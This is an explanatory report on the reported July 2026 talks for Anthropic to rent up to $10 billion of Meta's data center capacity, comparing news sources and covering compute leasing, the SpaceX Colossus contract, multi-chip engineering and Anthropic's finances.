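# Meta's Reported Talks to Rent Data Center Capacity to Anthropic

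## What does it mean to rent AI computing capacity?

In the AI industry, "compute" means computing capacity, mainly specialised chips and the power, cooling and networks they need. Under a compute lease, one company pays to use another's chips and data center for a set period. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026), the New York Times reported in July 2026 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, were in early talks about such a lease.

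### Inside an AI data center

Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which are used to train and run many AI models and are made mostly by Nvidia. Some companies design their own alternatives, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. The industry's standard rack is Nvidia's NVL72, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. It holds 72 GPUs on about half a square metre of floor. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 100 American homes use, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10 kilowatts.

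Engineers pack the chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, but this produces more heat than fans and air conditioners can remove. Instead, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and large chillers then release the heat outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators in reserve. An ordinary server hall therefore cannot house AI racks without modification, so spare floor space alone does not give a company spare computing capacity.

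Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use less than half of a site's power at peak load, about 41%. The other parts of the servers use 22%, switches and other computing equipment 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses the remaining 29% or so. These estimates are based largely on Nvidia's reference designs, and real sites vary.

### Why capacity comes in chips or gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the average electricity use of Seattle. Data center companies quote capacity in gigawatts because power is usually the hardest thing to get and because a site's power supply outlasts its machines. The power supply can also be known years before the chips are chosen. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company is preparing buildings and networks for 2028 and beyond but will choose the servers later.

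But power doesn't reliably show how much work a site can do, because some chips do far more per watt than others. Epoch AI also converts each site's hardware into a number of H100s, an older Nvidia GPU used as a common unit. The two measures can rank the same sites differently. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle draws 1,037 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws a fifth less power but has a quarter more compute. Meta's largest site on the list, Prometheus, draws 676 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 770,000 H100s.

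A "gigawatt" of capacity can mean the power that reaches the computers or the power that the whole site needs. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW by the first measure and 20.4 GW by the second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI (2025) gives a lower figure, $29 billion per gigawatt, mostly because it uses total facility power.

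Press reports often give the size of contracts in gigawatts too. Meta is itself a tenant. In June 2026 it agreed to take about 1.6 GW from the developer Crusoe at two sites, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (2026).

### Training and inference

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. In a large training run, many thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange results, so the tenant wants a big block of similar chips on a fast network, preferably in one place. Epoch AI notes that spreading a run over several data centers adds points of failure, though it can also let a developer use spare power in different regions.

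Inference splits up more easily, because one user's question does not depend on another's. Distance also adds little delay. In Epoch AI's worked example, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A developer can therefore serve its users from scattered sites, wherever capacity is free. Some chips suit only inference. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute* recounts that Meta has announced four generations of an inference chip called MTIA. Whether spare capacity is useful to a tenant depends on the job the tenant needs it for.

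### Three ways to sell capacity

The most basic product is raw capacity, rented in bulk to one large tenant. The seller supplies the building, power, cooling, chips and network, and keeps them running. The tenant brings its own models, software to assign work to the machines, and engineers who can deal with faults. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns AI data centers and sells capacity this way. It leases all of its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, more than 300 megawatts, to Anthropic for around $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, Tom's Hardware reported.

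The tenant has to do considerable work. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software to distribute its jobs across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different suppliers, and that the company told prospective shareholders this took years of significant investment. Few customers could do the same. A seller with a single capable tenant doesn't need a sales force or a billing system, but its site will sit empty if that tenant leaves and nobody replaces it.

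A managed cloud is a much larger undertaking for the seller. The main managed clouds are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. The seller divides its machines among many customers and adds storage, user accounts, security that separates customers from one another, metered billing and support staff. It also has to keep some machines free for future customers. The customer picks a type of machine from a menu, pays for the time it uses, and installs and runs its own software, while the seller takes care of the racks and chillers.

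The seller can also run a model on its machines itself and charge customers for the output. The customer's program sends a request through an API (application programming interface, a standard channel between two pieces of software) and receives an answer, and the customer usually pays by the amount of text. Amazon's Bedrock service works like this. The customer only has to write an application, but the seller needs a model that people will pay for. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly".

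Anthropic already has models and sells access to them, so it is looking to rent computing hardware. Meta had been considering offering both raw capacity and hosted models through its own cloud business, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarised.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale. Amazon, the clearest example, had about a third of the cloud market in May 2026 and planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, according to TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business ‘definitely on the table’, Mark Zuckerberg says*. Hyperscalers have other large businesses, such as shopping, software or advertising, whose profits help pay for the chips.

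A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the best known, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier. It has no older business to support it and borrows heavily. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) put its net interest expense for the quarter at $846 million, nearly a quarter of revenue. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings this year, about three times the revenue it expects. It can do this because it has a backlog of roughly $132.5 billion in business that customers have signed up for but CoreWeave has yet to deliver.

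That leaves a neocloud vulnerable to doubts about future demand. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October 2026 amid fears of an AI bubble, then rose over 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

### What a rented server does to the accounts

Discussions of these deals often use three accounting terms. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers. Depreciation spreads the cost of such an asset over the years the company expects to use it. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure.

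Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, expects it to last five years, and rents it out for the first two years at $30,000 a year. This example excludes electricity, staff and tax, and nobody uses the server after the lease ends.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Years 3 to 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Capital expenditure | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Free cash flow | −$70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
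| Depreciation | $20,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $10,000 | −$60,000 |

In the first year, the company reports a profit of $10,000 even though it has spent $70,000 more than it has received. Over all five years, both measures show a loss of $40,000. To break even, the owner has to earn about $13,300 a year from the server in years three to five, by renting it to a new tenant or using it itself, when newer chips are on sale. A short lease on long-lived hardware can therefore look profitable from the start, even though the owner bears the risk that the aging chips will earn too little after the lease ends.

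Meta's accounts show the same gap on a much larger scale. Meta (2026) reported $31.86 billion of cash from operations for the second quarter. After subtracting $30.12 billion for property and equipment and $0.96 billion of principal payments on finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit), it had free cash flow of $784 million. Depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) came to only $6.4 billion that quarter, so most of the cost of the new hardware has not yet been deducted from profit. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital expenditure rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter and free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion.

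### The two companies

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Some 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day, and ads brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). It needs compute to choose which posts and ads people see, and to train its own Muse models, which compete with Anthropic's. Meta now expects its capital expenditure for 2026 to reach $135 billion to $145 billion, a level comparable to that of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. When the talks were reported, Meta was the only one of the four that did not run a public cloud. By the end of that July, it was selling outside customers access to its Muse Spark model through an API, but it was not renting out the computers themselves.

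Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation that rents most of the computing capacity it uses, chiefly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. Even Anthropic Direct, its programme for setting up its own data centers, relies on partners to find the land and power and to manage the sites, with Anthropic paying them rent, Forlini reported.

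Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Meta spent $49.1 billion on property and equipment over the same six months, about a hundred times as much as Anthropic.

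## What was reported in July 2026, and on whose word?

On July 17, 2026, the New York Times reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent computing capacity from Meta, in a deal worth as much as $10 billion over two years. The newspaper cited three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Both companies declined to comment.

According to Quartz, a business news site, the Times reported that Anthropic had proposed the deal in June and that Meta was still considering it. The offer included the price and would have Anthropic pay Meta every month for two years, though either company could leave early. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

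It is unclear whether the three people worked for Meta, Anthropic or neither, so readers cannot judge their motives. Both companies had something to gain from the news. CNN's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) noted that investors wanted Meta to show that its spending on data centers would pay off. The news site BTW Media suggested that another supplier could strengthen Anthropic's bargaining position when it compares offers. Nothing shows that either company leaked the talks for these reasons.

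### Who else confirmed the talks

Three other news organisations had their own sources. Rooprai and Wang, writing for Reuters on the same day, relied on one person familiar with the matter, who gave the same main terms as the Times's sources and said they could still change. The person also said the talks had become complicated because Meta did not have a business that sold computing power. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters, and Meta did not immediately respond.

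CNBC and CNN reported less. Quartz reported that one person had told CNBC that very preliminary talks were underway. CNN's source also confirmed that the companies were at an early stage of discussing a deal, but called any specific numbers in the press speculative.

The table shows which claims each organisation got from its own sources. A dash means no account attributes the claim to that organisation's sources.

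| Claim | New York Times (three people) | Rooprai and Wang, Reuters (one person) | CNBC (one person) | CNN (one person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies are in early talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The talks may not lead to a deal | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic proposed the deal in June | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| It could be worth up to $10 billion over two years | Yes | Yes | – | Called the reported numbers speculative |
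| Anthropic would pay monthly | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Either company could leave early | Yes | Yes | – | – |

There is good evidence that the companies were in talks, because four newsrooms reported it from their own sources. Those sources may be fewer than six people, since the same person may have spoken to more than one newsroom. The detailed terms come only from the Times and Reuters.

The price is the least certain of those terms. CNN's source called $10 billion, the figure in most of the headlines, "speculative" but did not say it was wrong. The source may only have meant that the companies had not settled on a price. The Times could also have been right about what Anthropic proposed in June, even if Meta would never have signed at that price.

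A similar figure had appeared two weeks earlier, on July 2, in *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026). The three analysts, who work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, expected Meta to begin selling capacity with a ten-billion-dollar Anthropic deal. They were responding to a Bloomberg report of July 1 that Meta was building a cloud business. They called Anthropic their "prime suspect" but thought that OpenAI or Google could also become the customer. The number may already have been circulating in the industry, or the match may be a coincidence between two round numbers. The analysts cited no source for their forecast, so it does not confirm the Times's report.

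Their article also said that Meta was in final talks for private access to Anthropic's Claude models. Meta would be the customer in that arrangement, which is separate from the compute lease.

Much of the other coverage repeated these reports without adding evidence. Verdict retold the Reuters story. Bell (2026) relayed the Times's report in *Meta is reportedly considering a multibillion-dollar data center deal with Anthropic*, which was on the technology site Engadget by 4:51 p.m. New York time. The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* and Fierce Network's *Meta’s cloud push could get a boost from Anthropic* both drew on the Times and CNBC. All four articles relied on the same few unnamed people.

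### Where the accounts differ

Quartz and CNN give the Times's figure as "as much as" $10 billion, and Reuters gives it as "up to" $10 billion. The Next Web changed this maximum to "about" $10 billion, and Fierce Network changed it to "around". The News International, in *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026), wrote "more than", which turns the maximum into a minimum.

The News International cites only the Times, so "more than" is almost certainly a mistake. It also credits the Times with saying that Meta's lack of a compute business had complicated the talks, but Reuters attributed that remark, in nearly the same words, to its own source. The writer seems to have merged the two reports.

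Some outlets also overstated Meta's spending. The company planned capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to CNN. The Next Web wrote in the summary at the top of its article that Meta had already spent $145 billion, but in the text below it correctly called this the most Meta could spend during the year. The News International wrote of a "$145 billion infrastructure footprint", as if that were the value of what Meta had already built.

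The accounts also differ on who could end the contract, though a right for both companies is better supported. Citing the Times, SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic was seeking the option to cancel early. Quartz, citing the same article, wrote that either company could end the contract, and Reuters's source also said that both could leave. SiliconANGLE's version is compatible with this, because Anthropic would be seeking an exit right for itself if it asked for a mutual one. SiliconANGLE also likened the clause to one in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice.

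If only Anthropic could end the deal early, Meta would have to keep the machines available for two years without knowing whether the rent would continue. If either company could, Meta could take the machines back for its own models, so Anthropic could not count on having them for the full term.

One Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* ("Anthropic is in talks with Meta to rent its computing capacity", 2026), places the capacity in Meta's AI data center in Georgia and cites the Times. Data Center Map's *Meta Stanton Springs Campus* lists a group of Meta data centers in that state, in Social Circle, east of Atlanta.

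But nothing else connects the Georgia campus to Anthropic. Quartz, CNN, Reuters and SiliconANGLE give no location for the capacity, and BTW Media wrote that no public report had identified the sites. ServerNews may have kept a detail that the others left out, or it may have misread the Times article. It got at least one detail wrong, saying that Mark Zuckerberg made a remark on an investor conference call when he made it at Meta's annual shareholder meeting.

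### What no report disclosed

Apart from the unconfirmed Georgia claim, the reports leave out almost everything an engineer would need to know about the capacity. BTW Media's list of missing details includes the sites, chip type, power in megawatts, start date, price per unit, Anthropic's minimum purchase, and service levels (the supplier's promises about how reliably the machines will run). The reports also don't give the number of chips or say whether Anthropic wanted them for training or inference. They don't give the notice period for leaving early or mention any fee for doing so.

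SiliconANGLE guessed that Anthropic would probably choose Nvidia chips over Meta's MTIA 400, which came out in March 2026. The guess is reasonable because Anthropic's software already runs on Nvidia hardware, and adapting it to Meta's chips would take a lot of work.

SiliconANGLE also suggested that a deal might let Anthropic raise its rate limits, the caps on how much customers can use its models, as it did shortly after signing with SpaceX. Higher limits would fit a lease for inference rather than training, but the Times's sources are not on record about how Anthropic would use the capacity.

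Without a start date, it is also unclear whether Meta was offering machines that were already running, which it would have to take away from its own teams, or machines it had yet to install.

The lease's reported price isn't enough to work out its size, because prices per megawatt vary too much. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that contracts like SpaceX's bring in about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, and that Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly three times as much per megawatt as other suppliers charge. The reported maximum for the Meta deal comes to $5 billion a year. That would rent about 100 megawatts at SpaceX's price, or about 300 megawatts, roughly the size of SpaceX's whole Colossus 1 site, at a third of that price.

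### Why $10 billion is a ceiling

An early termination right lets a party end a contract before its term is over. The headline value of a lease includes every payment up to the last month, as if nobody will use this right. The $10 billion is therefore the most that Anthropic would pay under the reported terms, and the contract would not commit it to paying the whole sum.

Suppose that the companies sign at the full $10 billion and that Anthropic pays the same amount each month. Over 24 months, this comes to about $417 million a month. SiliconANGLE gives $416 million, but neither the Times's sources nor Reuters's are on record as giving a monthly figure, and dividing the maximum by 24 gives the same result. If one of the companies ends the contract after nine months, Meta will have received:

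9 × ($10 billion ÷ 24) = $3.75 billion

That is 37.5% of the headline value. Anthropic would not owe the other $6.25 billion unless the contract included a fee for leaving early.

| Contract ends after | Total paid | Share of the headline value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.25 billion | 12.5% |
| 9 months | $3.75 billion | 37.5% |
| 12 months | $5 billion | 50% |
| 24 months | $10 billion | 100% |

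The monthly payments might not be equal. If Meta handed over the machines in stages, Anthropic would probably pay less at first. For example, if the monthly payment doubled in the second year and the total stayed at $10 billion, Anthropic would pay about $278 million a month in the first year and $556 million a month in the second. On that schedule, a contract that ended after nine months would bring Meta $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total.

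How much money Meta could count on would depend largely on the notice period. If it were 90 days, as in the SpaceX contract, Anthropic would be committed at any moment to only about three more months of rent, or $1.25 billion at the even rate. For this reason, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the SpaceX contract, which nominally lasts three years, as effectively a three-month deal that renews automatically.

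A minimum purchase or a large exit fee would guarantee Meta more revenue. If Anthropic could instead pay only for the machines it used, it might pay less than the maximum even over the full two years. BTW Media noted that Meta's revenue would depend on how much capacity Anthropic took and how long the contract ran. It also warned against treating the $10 billion as backlog, since Anthropic had not signed a contract.

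Either company could have an exit right without expecting to use it. Anthropic might leave if it found cheaper capacity or needed less of it, and Meta might leave if it needed the chips for its own models. Meta would collect the full $10 billion only if both companies preferred the lease to their alternatives for two years.

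## Why did Anthropic want another supplier?

Anthropic made its proposal to Meta in June 2026, within three months of announcing large contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Most of the capacity in those contracts would arrive in 2027 or later, and customer demand for Claude already exceeded what Anthropic could serve.

### Growth far beyond the plan

Anthropic usually describes its growth with run-rate revenue, an estimate of annual revenue based on a short recent period. This is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). In early April, Anthropic (2026) put its run rate above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. By May the run rate had passed $47 billion, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed when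 it raised $65 billion from investors, partly to pay for more compute.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue supports the May run rate, which alone could mislead because it multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, even if that month was unusually good. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cites documents that put revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure averages about $3.8 billion a month, or $46 billion a year.

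Chief executive Dario Amodei told a developer conference in May that Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow 10 times in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualized rate of 80 times. He said this had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Both figures are annual rates, so the gap after one quarter was much less than eightfold. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every three months (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8 every three months. If the plan started from the right level, Anthropic ended March with about 1.7 times the business it had prepared for. That is still a large error for a company whose computing capacity takes years to build.

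### How the shortage reached customers

Anthropic had been rationing Claude for some time. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it announced weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It also said that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude.

By the following spring, the problem had spread well beyond a few heavy users. When it announced its Amazon contract in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that growth was putting "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. Service had become slower and less reliable for users on its free, Pro, Max and Team plans, especially at peak hours. Anthropic had also reduced how much Pro and Max subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, at those hours.

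In June, the shortage affected access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge from June 9 to June 22, but would then have to pay separately for usage. Anthropic planned to put the model back into subscriptions when it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026).

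Fable 5's absence that month was partly due to US export controls, not only a lack of compute. The controls made the model unavailable until July 1, according to a timeline in the newsletter Roo. When it returned, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it. Anthropic planned to end this arrangement on July 7, then extended it to July 12 and again to July 19. It was still in force on July 17, when the New York Times reported the Meta talks.

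By July 18 Anthropic had decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributed the original plan to concerns about capacity and the reversal to pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. Anthropic still rationed the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that subscribers' regular limits would fall by a third on July 20, when a temporary bonus ended, and that subscribers could use only half of the reduced limits on Fable 5.

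Anthropic itself blamed capacity for the poor service, and it relaxed several usage limits as soon as it found more capacity. This is better evidence of a shortage than the limits alone, which also stop heavy users from costing Anthropic more than they pay. In May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling the amount of Claude Code that paying subscribers could use in any five hours, ending the peak-hour reduction, and raising the limits for developers who use its Opus models through the API.

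### What Anthropic had already signed

The table shows the main supply contracts that Anthropic had announced by July 17, 2026.

| Supplier | Announced | Value | Capacity | Chips | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | November 18, 2025 | $30 billion | Not given for the $30 billion; up to 1 GW more | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Not disclosed |
| Google, with the chip company Broadcom | April 6, 2026 | Not disclosed | 5 GW, starting to arrive in 2027 | Google TPUs | Not disclosed |
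| Amazon | April 20, 2026 | More than $100 billion | Up to 5 GW, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | Mainly Amazon Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Ten years |
| SpaceX | May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion in total | More than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus II | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | Through May 2029, with early exit for either side |

The size of the Google contract is a little uncertain. Anthropic first announced only "multiple gigawatts", and DataCenterNews' *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026) put it at roughly 3.5 GW. In May, Anthropic put it at 5 GW. The contract may have grown, or the two figures may be based on different measures of power.

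Some of this capacity is optional or capped. Amazon's "up to 5 GW" is a maximum, and Anthropic has an option to buy later generations of Amazon's chips. In its Microsoft announcement, Anthropic (2025) committed to buying $30 billion of capacity, but the additional capacity was capped at one gigawatt, with no minimum stated. Anthropic also plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers with Fluidstack, which builds and runs them. It has "expressed interest" in developing data centers in orbit with SpaceX, but neither company has to proceed. The Meta proposal was at a similarly early stage, because the companies were still talking.

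Anthropic could have contracts for so much power and still be short of it because most of that power would not arrive until 2027 or later. Google and Amazon together had promised up to 10 gigawatts, but Google's share would only begin to arrive in 2027, and Amazon expected to deliver less than a tenth of the combined total by the end of 2026. SpaceX initially offered far less, 300 megawatts, but Anthropic could use it within a month.

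### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The acquisition included the Colossus data centers in Memphis, which xAI had built for its own Grok models. Anthropic's announcement in May covered all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Two weeks later, SpaceX described a larger arrangement in its filing to sell shares to the public. The amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the total as about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II, plus ordinary processors, storage and networking. About 100,000 of the GPUs are therefore probably in Colossus II. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer GB200 chips, and reports that Anthropic wanted them mainly for inference.

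According to the filing, the $1.25 billion a month pays for capacity at both sites, though Quartz and other outlets describe it as rent for Colossus 1.

Anthropic pays the full rate through May 2029 and a reduced fee for May and June 2026, while SpaceX hands over the machines. The full rate therefore applies for 35 months:

35 × $1.25 billion = $43.75 billion

The reduced fees bring the total close to the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

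Anthropic has not committed to paying all of this. According to the first version of the filing, on May 20, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. A week later, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that he described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that SpaceX did so because it might need the compute back.

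On June 1, SpaceX amended its filing to say that either company can give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been giving the shortest time the contract could last. If he meant that neither company could give notice until day 180, the minimum would be about 270 days, which doesn't fit the filing. The filing is the better guide because a company can face legal claims over errors in a prospectus.

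Under the terms in the filing, Anthropic was firmly committed at the start to about six months of payments, including two months at the reduced fee. Those payments add up to less than $7.5 billion, under a sixth of the headline total.

The same clause put Anthropic's supply at risk. If the initial period began in May, SpaceX could give notice in August and have its machines back in November, before any of Google's new capacity arrived. Anthropic therefore had a reason in June to look for a second source of finished capacity, although no report says this was why it approached Meta.

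### Why rent machines that a rival built for itself?

SpaceX and Meta both develop models that compete with Claude, so neither is an obvious supplier for Anthropic. But both own working data centers with the chips already installed, which are very hard to get quickly.

A company that rents a finished data center doesn't have to wait for construction. A new 100-megawatt data center on an empty site takes about two years to bring into service, according to an industry benchmark that SpaceX cites. SpaceX says it started up the first cluster at Colossus in 122 days, using the shell of an old factory, and the first cluster at Colossus II in 91 days. Those two figures come from a document meant to attract investors, and they don't cover the rest of either site.

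Waiting would have been expensive for Anthropic because customers who reach a usage limit may switch to OpenAI or another developer. Anthropic also had cash after its May funding round, so it was limited more by machines than by money.

A short lease also protects Anthropic if its forecasts are wrong again. It badly underestimated demand in the first quarter and could just as easily overestimate it in a later one. A lease it can exit lets Anthropic add machines now and give them up if growth slows or if the Google and Amazon capacity arrives on time. The terms proposed to Meta were similar, with monthly payments and an exit right for both companies.

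The main disadvantage of renting from a rival is that it has spare machines only while its own models don't need them. SpaceX tells investors that the arrangement lets it earn money from some of its capacity and still take that capacity back for its own projects. Colossus 1 was free because SpaceX had moved the training of its next Grok model to Colossus II. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw the deal as a bad sign for Grok, arguing in a post quoted by Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that a company trying to keep up with the leading models would not hand over its computing capacity. If Mollick is right, SpaceX is unlikely to want the machines back soon, but it could become a stronger competitor and a less dependable supplier if it catches up.

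For this reason, such leases suit inference better than training. If Anthropic lost a site that was running its models for users, it could send their requests to other sites and temporarily tighten usage limits, but losing a site in the middle of a long training run would delay a new model.

Renting from a competitor might also expose Anthropic's models, its most valuable property. SpaceX's filing says that the customer keeps ownership of its content, models and data, but that statement does not describe the technical measures that keep SpaceX's staff from accessing them.

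### Running Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. This lets it buy from more suppliers when Nvidia's chips are scarce, but it has to repeat much of its engineering for each type of chip.

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. To make this fast, engineers write small programs called kernels, closely tailored to the memory and arithmetic units of a particular chip. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a TPU or a Trainium chip. Each type of chip also needs its own compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions the chip can run. Trainium depends on an Amazon toolkit called Neuron. *AI Power Couple Recommits* reported that Anthropic agreed to help develop it.

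The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers also have to split them across many. The best way to split a model depends on how the chips are connected, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon connect theirs differently. A split that works well on one system can leave the chips in another waiting for data. Chips can also round numbers slightly differently, so Anthropic has to check that Claude's answers are equally good on all of them.

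Anthropic has to repeat much of this work for each new model and each new generation of hardware. The Amazon contract alone covers three generations of Trainium. Nvidia's engineers do some of the work, because the 2025 agreement commits the two companies to adapting Claude to Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips to Claude. Anthropic's announcements don't include the cost of this work, so it is hard to say how much of the saving from cheaper chips is spent on engineers.

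Anthropic argues that the variety is worth having because the company can give each job to the chips that do it best and keep Claude running if one supplier has trouble. The argument is stronger for inference than for training, because once engineers have adapted Claude to all three kinds of chip, Anthropic can send a user's question to whichever has room. Mixing chips is much harder in a large training run, because the slowest ones hold up the rest. Three pools of chips are therefore less flexible than one pool of the same total size.

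If Meta had offered only its own MTIA chips, Anthropic would have had at most two years to recover the cost of adapting Claude to them.

### Could Anthropic afford its commitments?

The announced values of the Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts total about $175 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May 2026. The Google contract would add an unknown amount. The $321.4 billion of future leases in Anthropic's later filing may overlap with these contracts.

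Anthropic will have to pay many of these costs even if its revenue falls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to bring in more cash than it spent by 2028, a target it had already pushed back as compute and training costs rose. Competition was also putting pressure on its prices. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Fable 5 at a third of the cost, and Chinese developers were undercutting Western ones on less advanced models. If customers moved to cheaper models, Anthropic would still owe Amazon for capacity it had ordered years earlier.

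Some of Anthropic's suppliers also fund it. Amazon had invested $8 billion by April, then added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. These investments give the suppliers a reason to keep Anthropic in business, but also mean that part of the money Anthropic spends on compute comes from the companies selling it. Anthropic's ability to sign large contracts is therefore weaker evidence of its financial health than it would be if all its money came from customers.

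Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than it had planned, and the company was no longer clearly losing money on its operations. Compute cost slightly less than half of its revenue in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) reported in August that documents for investors showed positive adjusted operating income for the quarter. Anthropic's largest commitments also stretch over many years. If spread evenly, $100 billion over ten years is $10 billion a year, less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone.

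This is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic couldn't pay its bills in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years. Companies choose which costs to leave out of an "adjusted" profit, and one quarter is a short record. The shortage may also have made the quarter look better, because Anthropic couldn't spend money on machines that nobody could supply. Its compute costs will rise when the Google and Amazon capacity arrives, and revenue will have to rise too.

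A lease like the one proposed to Meta would add little to that long-term risk. If demand kept growing, Anthropic would have more machines while it waited for capacity from its larger contracts. If demand fell, it could leave the Meta lease early, though its commitment to Amazon would still run until 2036.

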